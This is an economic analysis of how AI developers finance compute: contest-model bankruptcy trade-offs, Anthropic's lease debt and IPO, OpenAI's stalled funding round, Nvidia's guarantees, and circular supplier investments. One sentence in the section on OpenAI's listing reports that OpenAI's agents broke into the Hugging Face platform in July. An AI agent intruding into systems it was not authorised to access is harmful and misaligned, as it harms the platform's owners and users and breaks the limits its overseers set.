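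Suppose a firm has $40 billion in reserve. Next year it will take in $100 billion with probability 0.7, or $50 billion with probability 0.3, and it has no other costs. It can safely commit to $90 billion of compute, since even in the bad case it has $50 billion of revenue plus its reserve. If it commits to $140 billion, it survives only in the good case. Any amount in between is just as risky as $140 billion and buys less compute, so the choice is between $90 billion and $140 billion.

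The larger purchase wipes out the firm's chances three times in ten. To make up for that, it has to raise the chance of winning among survivors by a factor of more than 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. If rivals spend $360 billion, Tullock's formula gives:

- with $90 billion: 90 ÷ 450 = 20%
- with $140 billion: 140 ÷ 500 = 28%, or 19.6% after allowing for bankruptcy

The larger purchase multiplies the chance of winning by only 1.40, so a firm that cares only about winning should buy $90 billion of compute. The size of the prize, V, doesn't affect this choice, because making V ten times as large multiplies the value of both options by ten. The firm's beliefs about its own revenue matter much more. If it thought the good case had a probability of 0.72, it should make the larger purchase.

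Other modest changes in the assumptions would also make the gamble worth taking. It would be worthwhile if rivals spent $500 billion, because a firm with a small share of total spending gains more from each extra dollar. It would also be worthwhile if the firm saw a one in twenty chance of being rescued from bankruptcy with its compute intact. A government or large cloud company that looked likely to step in could therefore encourage the gamble, and might then have to pay for it.

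A firm may be able to do better than either choice by delaying part of its purchase. Suppose it signs for $90 billion, sees its revenue, and in the good case spends the spare $50 billion on short-term compute at twice the normal price. That buys another $25 billion worth, which raises its chance in the good case to 115 ÷ 475, or 24%. Its overall chance is then almost 23%, better than with either fixed purchase. This only works if someone has spare chips to rent and they arrive in time to matter. More cash would also help, since with $90 billion in reserve instead of $40 billion, the firm could commit to $140 billion and survive in either case.

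### What executives say they would risk

Amodei has described this problem more often than any other head of a frontier developer. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, he called it a "cone of uncertainty". Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of $8 billion to $10 billion, and he didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025). Yet Anthropic already had to decide how much compute to order for 2027. He also suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk by committing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* interpreted this as a criticism of competitors such as OpenAI.

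Two months later, Patel asked Amodei why he wouldn't buy as much compute as possible if he believed his own forecast. Amodei had said he expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps within one to three years.

Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure when the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. But if he did and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that would save the company. The same would happen if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late.

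Amodei said that spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion would bring only limited gains. Patel replied that the gains would be substantial if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but said such a competitor might go bankrupt first. That gives a cautious firm another reason to wait, since an overstretched rival may drop out of the race.

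A rough calculation shows what Amodei's position requires. Suppose four rivals each spend $300 billion a year. In the simple contest, a firm that matches them wins 20% of the time, and one that spends $1 trillion wins 45% of the time if it survives. A firm that cared only about winning should spend the $1 trillion if its chance of survival is above 44%. If r is one half, which weakens the effect of money, spending $1 trillion gives a 31% chance of winning, and the firm should do it only if its chance of survival is above 64%. Amodei gave no odds. But the $1 trillion order would have needed two more years of tenfold growth, and someone confident about AGI could easily put the chance of that growth below 44%.

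His answers also suggest that he doesn't hold the winner-take-all belief, at least not in its pure form. When Patel asked how AI companies would ever make a profit, Amodei described a few firms, perhaps three, selling somewhat different models, all at healthy margins. He expected them to spend about half of their compute on research, because research has diminishing returns and a company without revenue couldn't raise money for the next year's compute. The interview is good evidence that fear of bankruptcy restrains Anthropic. Because Amodei expects the runner-up to do well, it is weaker evidence about how a firm would behave if it thought second place was worthless.

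The prospectus seems closer to that belief. The blogger thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company could hold both views if it expects several firms to succeed and strongly fears not being one of them.

### Whether the spending matches the words

Amodei's caution is hard to dismiss as talk, because he acted on it at first when ordering compute, and Anthropic lost business as a result. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, far above the top of the range he had given at DealBook. When the chip shortage in the spring made Anthropic limit use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according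 to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

The reporters Muppidi and Huang write that Anthropic then spent months signing dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and former cryptocurrency miners, and also explored converting old coal plants. The company now aims to double its computing power in 2027. Its total commitments of about $900 billion might seem to contradict what Amodei said about restraint.

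However, its September reserves of $132 billion could cover the first year's payments even if its revenue fell a lot. Later payments would be harder to cover, because they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, the company would fall short by $36 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on Tom's Hardware's figures. At that rate, they would increase the annual shortfall to about $51 billion, before staff costs. The September reserves would cover that for about two and a half years, and the company has since raised more money by selling shares.

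So the commitments look like a bet that Anthropic could survive for some time if its revenue stopped growing but did not fall. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that the commitments "don't seem so large" compared with the company's cash and yearly revenue, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. That is fair for the first year but less convincing for later ones, because Anthropic can spend its reserves only once, while the payments recur. To earn the money back rather than just survive, Anthropic would need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes.

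In the same interview Amodei said that the company tries to "err on the low side and buy more on the spot market". A week earlier he had told investors that high margins and a large cash balance also make the bet less risky. Anthropic is therefore waiting for better information and holding a bigger reserve, both of which improve the odds in the ruin example. Waiting meant buying $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Ghaffary and Forgash report that securing computing power was one of Anthropic's main reasons for going public.

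### Richer firms and bolder words

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than that of over-investing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw a higher risk in building too slowly.

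Google and Meta's balance sheets could explain why they are willing to spend more than Amodei, even if they don't believe in the prize more strongly than he does. Both companies earn large profits from advertising, and Pichai added on the same call that Google could put surplus data centres to other uses. In the ruin example, they are firms with enough in reserve to survive the bad case. Such a firm should buy the larger amount even if its opinion of AGI is the same as Amodei's.

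This explanation fits OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, less well, since his company had no such cushion. At Stanford University in 2024, he said that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it was on course to create more value than it burned and could find a way to pay the bills. The second condition implies that OpenAI has a budget cap. His remark fits a capped firm in Tullock's contest, which spends whatever it can get and would spend more if it could. He was still untroubled in late 2026, when he told an interviewer that things would sometimes go wrong but that "the overall trend is that huge value is being created" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, 2026).

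### Belief, bargaining and salesmanship

All of these men also had a financial interest in how their remarks were received. Pichai was speaking to analysts who wanted to know whether the spending would pay off. Amodei gave his November warnings about overspending to people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares. Axios suggested in April that Wall Street was rewarding Anthropic's discipline, while demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after its heavy spending on compute. Executives raising money have good reason to sound careful when investors are nervous and bold when they hope for AGI.

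The prospectus also warns the same investors that Anthropic's decisions may go against their expectations, and that some future investments may look excessively large at first sight, according to Infobae's *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly to avoid being sued, so this one doesn't prove that Anthropic plans to bet everything. But it keeps that option open, and outside shareholders would struggle to stop the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

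Firms can also aim statements about spending at rivals. In Tullock's contest, a firm with plenty of money may cut back if it becomes convinced that another will spend enormous sums, because its own dollars then buy a smaller share. Talk of limitless spending could therefore deter such a firm. It does not deter a capped firm, which still spends all it has because an extra dollar would be worth more than it costs, but it might discourage that firm's investors. Amodei's complaint that other companies haven't "written down the spreadsheet" could similarly make lenders and shareholders more nervous about his competitors, though outsiders can't tell whether he intended that.

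He has also bargained publicly over slowing down. The Los Angeles Times reported that in a December 2026 essay he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because the United States has to stay ahead of China, but argued for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position fits a firm that fears falling behind, but also one that would be content with its current place and wants its rivals to stay in theirs.

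A company's sacrifices are more informative than any of these remarks. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying its Mythos models over hacking risks, The Straits Times reported. He was answering a critic of the company's safety record, so he had a motive to make the sacrifice sound large. But if his account is roughly right, Anthropic gave up months that a firm convinced of a winner-take-all race would have considered too valuable to lose, and it didn't do so because it was short of money.

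## How belief is turned into money

Few developers can fund the race to AGI with their own money. People who doubt that funding limits the pace often argue that investors will provide the money because they share the founders' belief in an enormous prize. This argument is more plausible for shareholders than for lenders.

### The same belief held by a shareholder and a bank

Suppose a company needs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth $2 trillion. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Its expected value is $100 billion, so an investor who accepts these odds can reasonably pay $10 billion for a tenth of it. A bank that accepts the same odds can't lend the $10 billion at 10% interest, because it would get back $11 billion one time in twenty and nothing the rest of the time. To break even, the bank would have to be owed $200 billion, which is what the investor's tenth would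 be worth if the company won.

The winner-take-all belief makes lending even less attractive. If five equal firms are racing and the losers keep almost nothing, each firm has an 80% chance of being unable to pay its debts. A lender who believed this would refuse all five or ask for a guarantee from someone richer. So when a lender offers a frontier developer ordinary terms without a guarantee, it probably doesn't expect a winner-take-all outcome before the loan is due.

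Shareholders' beliefs are harder to infer. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the price, the $1.5 trillion valuation at Anthropic's listing requires roughly $535 billion to $700 billion. Revenue would have to grow 60% to 70% a year for four years from an annualised $81 billion in October 2026. That would be difficult for any company, but Anthropic had just grown 45% in a single quarter. An investor who expected such growth could pay the price without expecting anyone to win decisively. An investor who thought the ordinary business was worth only $1 trillion could also pay it if they saw a one in forty chance of a prize worth $20 trillion.

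Other analysts think the ordinary business would have to be much larger. The research firm New Constructs calculated that a $2 trillion valuation required $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035, as 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*. That assumes an after-tax profit margin of about 10%. At 30%, $1.2 trillion would be enough.

Investors' expectations for Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. These investors seem to have been paying for sales, although slower sales could also lower a believer's estimate of Anthropic's chance of winning the race to AGI.

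### How Anthropic borrowed $34.5 billion for chips

Lenders have nevertheless provided very large sums. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In an August 2026 case study, Epoch AI traced the nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it early that year, before they could see Anthropic's revenue take off.

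The largest part of the debt, $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, works as follows:

1. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages, along with Blackstone and several global banks, commit the money to a company called AI XPV Platform.
2. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and owns them.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
4. AI XPV Platform uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the debt.
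5. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral and the chip company Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses.

AI XPV Platform is a special purpose company, set up for a particular transaction. Lenders can see exactly which payments and racks back their loan, and Broadcom can limit in advance what it might owe. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt doesn't greatly exceed the collateral.

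Broadcom's promise is a backstop. The company doesn't put up the money, but it earns more when customers deploy more TPUs, and it has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic. The lenders divided the debt into three parts, called tranches, with different protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
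| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the whole $34.5 billion is outstanding, and the racks sell for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 investors, who are owed $30 billion, take all of that, Broadcom pays them the other $15 billion, and the B investors get nothing. If the racks sell for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 investors are repaid in full without Broadcom's help, and the B investors share the remaining $2 billion.

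Broadcom's exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion. Leaving aside interest and legal costs, the A1 and A2 investors would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom couldn't pay. They can therefore invest without an opinion about AGI and with hardly any opinion about Anthropic.

### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% measures

The B investors accept much more of the risk that Anthropic will fail, and they receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. Epoch treats this gap as an upper bound on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to the A2 investors, because they are also first in line for the money from the racks. Without the backstop, they would still be paid before the B investors and would presumably accept somewhat less than 8.5%.

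I think Epoch's upper bound may be too low for two reasons. First, it applies to interest rates in a deal where investors had to supply only $4.5 billion without support. The same investors might have refused to lend $34.5 billion on those terms, or asked for far more than 8.5%. If so, the backstop made the large loan possible and could have been worth much more to Anthropic than the gap in rates suggests. Second, Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease after a default, which might keep payments coming to everyone, including the B investors, so 8.5% may be lower than the rate for a loan backed only by Anthropic's promise to pay.

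The gap also doesn't give the probability that Anthropic will default. Roughly, the extra interest needed to cover expected losses is:

extra interest ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost

If B investors expected to lose everything in a default, 2.75 points would compensate them for a 2.75% chance of default each year. If they expected to lose half, the same 2.75 points would compensate them for a 5.5% chance. They probably also want some reward for uncertainty, which would make the implied chance lower.

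The 2.75-point gap is fairly small in dollars. On the $24 billion A2 tranche it comes to $660 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. By comparison, repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes an average of $6.9 billion a year before interest. A founder who believes in a decisive win would gladly pay another 2.75 points, and so would many who don't. Finding lenders for the whole amount at any rate near this one is harder.

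### Who pays for the buildings

Companies have also borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips at five sites. They lease these to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. The table lists each site's debt, from Epoch's study, and the power available to its computers. The last column divides the debt by the power.

| Site | Sponsor | Power for computers | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
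|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

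Here the lenders depend on Fluidstack's rent, which Google backs. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the developer.

Google's promise takes effect only when a lease begins, after TeraWulf delivers the building. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish it. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, and Epoch thinks the rate partly reflects the risk of delays and the limits on Google's support.

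The building lenders also have to look further ahead than the chip lenders. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, but Anthropic leases the TPU racks for only five. For the last five years of the building lease, someone will have to want new chips there, or at least keep paying for the old ones.

### Whether growing revenue is enough

Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint on frontier compute, at least in the near term. Anthropic had not needed to raise the full cost itself, because its future payments had attracted the capital. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described the TPU deal as the start of a platform to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At that deal's price per gigawatt, the systems for 20 gigawatts would cost somewhat under $700 billion, excluding buildings.

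The conclusion assumes that the developers' revenue keeps growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May and $81 billion at the end of October. Even at the slower third-quarter pace of 45%, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, about as fast as Anthropic's compute spending has been growing. At 20% a quarter, revenue would only double.

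Lenders have reason to worry about a slowdown because Anthropic would still owe its lease payments. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. To keep paying for a five-year lease, Anthropic will have to release one successful model after another.

But borrowing became more expensive even as revenue grew. In October, Anthropic was reportedly arranging finance for another 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs, and Blackstone's funds planned to provide $9 billion of debt at a yield above 10%. 吕 interprets the high yield as a sign that lenders had become wary of so many AI companies seeking money at once. The comparison with the 8.5% on the B tranche is imperfect, because the new debt may have different protection. Still, Anthropic was by then several times larger than when it arranged its early loans, and its growth was apparently not enough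 to keep borrowing cheap while lenders worried about the whole industry.

Epoch's case also depends on a guarantor. Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of the TPU deal, according to *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. When Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, sought similar finance for the company's customers in August, he offered to cover at most 25% of project costs. Apollo, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others signed non-binding letters of intent for up to $500 billion. By late November they had paid out nothing, and investors were asking for guarantees above 25% for weaker borrowers.

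### OpenAI's unfinished round

Share prices fell as lenders became more cautious. A BlackRock fund of semiconductor shares lost about 16% between October 2 and October 20. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and November 19, the day Anthropic listed, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI and whether it would earn a return. After the midterm elections in November, they also feared tougher regulation.

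OpenAI was trying to sell shares during this fall. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to decide. It closed a first part of about $11 billion on November 6 but had trouble raising the rest, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*. In early December the Financial Times reported that the company was still struggling, though SoftBank and the venture capital firm Sequoia were expected to contribute.

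The investors complained mostly about money. OpenAI had an operating loss, including share-based pay, of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Anthropic lost $1.3 billion over nine months. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI told investors in September its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. 吕 attributes most of the difference to accounting, because OpenAI leaves out the share of sales that its cloud partners keep, while Anthropic includes it. One adviser to wealthy investors said none of their clients wanted OpenAI's shares.

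An investor who believes the race to AGI is winner-take-all might care little about one quarter's loss, unless it made OpenAI less likely to survive until AGI is built. Some of OpenAI's backers argued instead that two companies with such different losses shouldn't have similar valuations. They were comparing the companies as businesses, which supports the claim in *Finance and AI Timelines* that most investors are paying for customers and profits.

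By selling $30 billion of shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation, OpenAI would have given up about 2.1% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have given up less than 5%. A founder who held the winner-take-all belief, and thought another $10 billion would help, should have accepted a much lower price rather than raise less. But by early December OpenAI had cut its valuation by only about a tenth. It may have feared how a deeper cut would affect lenders, earlier investors and employees who own shares. It had also raised $122 billion in March, so perhaps it could wait.

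At OpenAI's latest rate of loss, $20 billion would last about four and a half months, or somewhat longer because the loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. OpenAI has no credit rating, which makes affordable loans harder to get, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The company forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, and it needs investors to trust that forecast well before they can check it.

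A stock market listing would give OpenAI another source of money, but the company has moved it from 2026 to the first half of 2027. TechCentral.ie attributes the delay to Anthropic's flotation. That doesn't fit the order of events, because Yeni Şafak had already reported the plan to wait in October, when Anthropic first published its prospectus. WGCU links the postponement to OpenAI's agents breaking into the software platform Hugging Face in July. In November, Altman said only, "We will go public at some point."

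### Nvidia's guarantees

OpenAI's largest known backstop is Nvidia's August 2026 agreement to guarantee up to $105 billion towards the land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres in Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank and will lease the site to OpenAI for 20 years. According to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion but limited its promise to the first half of the project.

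Nvidia explained its reasons in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, writing that many AI cloud companies and model makers were "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". In this report's terms, their budget caps were too low for the chips they wanted. The Ohio site will host almost only Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia expects each generation of that equipment to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue.

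At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, that would be a gross profit of about $113 billion to $150 billion from one generation of chips, more than the guarantee. Nvidia could therefore make money even if OpenAI eventually defaulted and Nvidia had to pay the full amount. It only needs to believe that somebody will buy the chips before the rent payments stop, not that OpenAI will reach AGI. But the guarantee covers only the site, so OpenAI or its lenders still have to find the $150 billion or more that Nvidia hopes to earn from the chips.

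The guarantee also offers little help today, because it takes effect in phases as the data centres become ready and meet other conditions. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. The amount Nvidia could owe then falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

Nvidia became more cautious within weeks of making the promise. It had been helping neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, by guaranteeing their leases and sometimes renting its chips back from them. In August it paused some of these deals, and in October Huang told neocloud executives that they would need upfront payments from customers to get chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*. Huang resigned in November. His interim successor, the finance chief Colette Kress, had already doubted some of the larger deals.

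On her first earnings call as interim chief executive, Colette Kress said Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds apply only if the neoclouds arrange their own financing and get the capacity running. If they miss their deadlines, she said, "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore." The conditions cover $32 billion of possible future payments. According to Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026), Reuters and the Wall Street Journal described the change as a pause on new revenue-sharing deals, in which Nvidia helps a neocloud and takes part of its income, but Kress called it a clarification of existing terms.

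Nvidia has so far mostly pulled back from making new promises. Its maximum exposure to guarantees rose during the quarter, from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, and it had not yet had to pay out on any of them. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius rose more than 10% after the call, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding*, so their investors had perhaps expected worse. But an analyst at the bank UBS estimated that a pullback could remove $50 billion or more from the market. Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, said many neoclouds would struggle to borrow without Nvidia's guarantees.

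Anthropic is affected too. In November, the British neocloud Nscale was still negotiating with Nvidia and other investors over a $45 billion data centre for Anthropic in West Virginia.

Nvidia pulled back despite having $43.8 billion of free cash flow in the quarter. But it had committed roughly $390 billion to its own suppliers, and Kress said those suppliers would come first. A developer that depends on its supplier's guarantee can therefore lose access to money when that supplier's priorities change, even if the developer's own prospects are as good as before.

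### Anthropic's listing

While OpenAI struggled to fill its round, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The sales totaled $107.3 billion, and Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees and expenses, according to Observer.

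The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. If Anthropic had sold its new shares at the closing price, it would have raised another $13.6 billion, although it might not have found enough buyers at that price. Investors still gave Anthropic more than it asked for, despite the fall in AI shares. The proceeds, together with the reserves Anthropic held in September, would cover about two years of its compute commitments at their average annual level up to 2030.

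Much of this demand may have come from investors who preferred Anthropic to other AI companies. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital asked for $5 billion of the shares, called the listing one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He said Altimeter had reduced its holdings in companies that make chips and build data centres. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". If so, part of Anthropic's new money might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, and the listing added less than $105 billion to the industry's total budget.

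Anthropic's prospectus predicted that AI would transform the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet". Industrialisation and electricity made many companies rich, so a buyer could accept this prediction and still expect several AI developers to prosper.

### Money that returns to the supplier

All seven companies in the private placement sell products or services that Anthropic uses, or that go into the machines it uses:

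| Buyer | Shares bought | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud capacity and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud capacity |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Custom chip designs and networking |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing, through its parent TSMC |

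Some of the $26 billion came from earlier decisions to invest. Google's purchase reduced what it still owed under an earlier funding agreement, and AMD's counted towards an earlier commitment. Together, the two purchases make up $12.5 billion, nearly half the total.

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who then spends it on the supplier's products. Suppose Anthropic spends Nvidia's $10 billion investment on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its cash back, records $10 billion of sales, and owns $10 billion of Anthropic shares. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion to supply. Total AI investment and total AI chip sales would each include the $10 billion, although no money had come from outside the two companies.

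The cost to Nvidia depends on whether it could have sold the chips it supplied to Anthropic to someone else. If it could have, it gave up a full-price sale, and its investment was a $10 billion bet. If the chips would have gone unsold, the bet cost it $2.5 billion or less, so circular deals become more tempting for a supplier as ordinary demand weakens. In August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next fiscal year and said that demand was growing at 100%, according to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. But Huang reportedly warned his finance team in the same month that Nvidia might end up with a glut of chip wafers and memory it had committed to buying.

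These deals can make it look as if more money is invested out of belief in AGI than really is, because a supplier may buy shares partly to win orders. Nvidia makes a profit of $7.50 on every $10 of extra chip sales, so it could overpay for a customer's shares and still gain. Its investments are therefore weak evidence of how likely it thinks the customer is to reach AGI. This matters less for Anthropic, because public investors with no chips to sell supplied about three quarters of the money and paid the same price.

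Nvidia's investment matters more for younger developers. Hindustan Times reported that Nvidia took part in 129 venture capital deals in 2026 up to November 10. Those deals, including the money other investors put in, made up 27% of the value of all venture capital deals worldwide. Nvidia was also finalising a large investment that would value Thinking Machines Lab at $40 billion. That company spends heavily on compute but has not yet found a way to earn substantial revenue. Some founders of companies with little or no sales said they could struggle to raise capital if Nvidia stopped investing.

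A supplier can also make demand for its customers' services appear stronger by agreeing to buy those services itself. Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until April 2032, starting with a $6.3 billion order. The agreement makes CoreWeave more likely to repay its bank loans, but it isn't evidence that anyone else wants the capacity.

Guarantees inside the circle are also least reliable when lenders most need them, because if AI companies began to default, Nvidia would owe money on its guarantees while its chip sales were falling. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would not appear. Google is exposed because it owns shares in Anthropic, sells it compute, resells its models and supports the rent on some of its data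 centres.

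## Where money has been the limit, and where chips and power have

Several companies have set out to build frontier models and then stopped, joined a richer company or changed their legal form. Their founders usually blamed the cost of compute, which is a less embarrassing explanation than a lack of customers. A company's actions after it got funding, or the amount of money it had left when it gave up, are more reliable evidence of whether money was the limit.

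### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to its tax filing. DeepMind, the Google laboratory that OpenAI's founders saw as their main rival, spent about $442 million in total that year.

Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars, but disagreed about who should control it. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In September 2017, Brockman and the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that this could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk stopped his donations during the talks, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs. In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would have funded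 it. The others refused, and he left.

OpenAI might have had Musk's money if it had let him control it. It didn't have enough money on terms its other founders could accept, and the quarrel with Musk made the shortage worse.

The founders may also have wanted to get rich. In private notes from 2017, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman wondered what would take him to $1 billion. Compute was also not the only expense. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing and supercomputers, and to attract and keep talented people.

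What OpenAI did next is better evidence than anything the founders wrote. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI's largest language model at the time, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. Less than a year later it published GPT-3, with 175 billion, which it had trained on a Microsoft cluster. The model saw about 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb the run took:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

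OpenAI spent new money on compute within a year, as a firm limited by money would. A wish to get rich could explain why the founders preferred to sell shares rather than ask for donations, but it doesn't explain why they bought so much compute.

### Three start-ups that gave up in 2024

Over five months in 2024, the leaders of three well-known start-ups left for much larger companies and took many of their staff with them.

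| Start-up | Raised from investors | Leaders left | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | about $1.5 billion | March 2024 | Microsoft |
| Adept | about $415 million | June 2024 | Amazon |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | August 2024 | Google |

Adept was building AI that could operate office software. When it stopped building its own general models, it said that continuing would have meant devoting a lot of attention to fundraising. This is plausible, because all the money Adept ever raised would have bought only about half of the machines used to train GPT-4, which cost $800 million. But Adept's published models were far smaller than the leading ones, so it was still trying to reach the frontier when it gave up.

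Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, had about 20 million monthly users. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times in October 2024 that training frontier models had become extremely expensive and hard to finance even for a large start-up. The company's announcement two months earlier had given a different reason, that many more ready-trained models were available from others. If one of those models was good enough for its users, Character.AI had less reason to train its own, and might not have done so even with more money.

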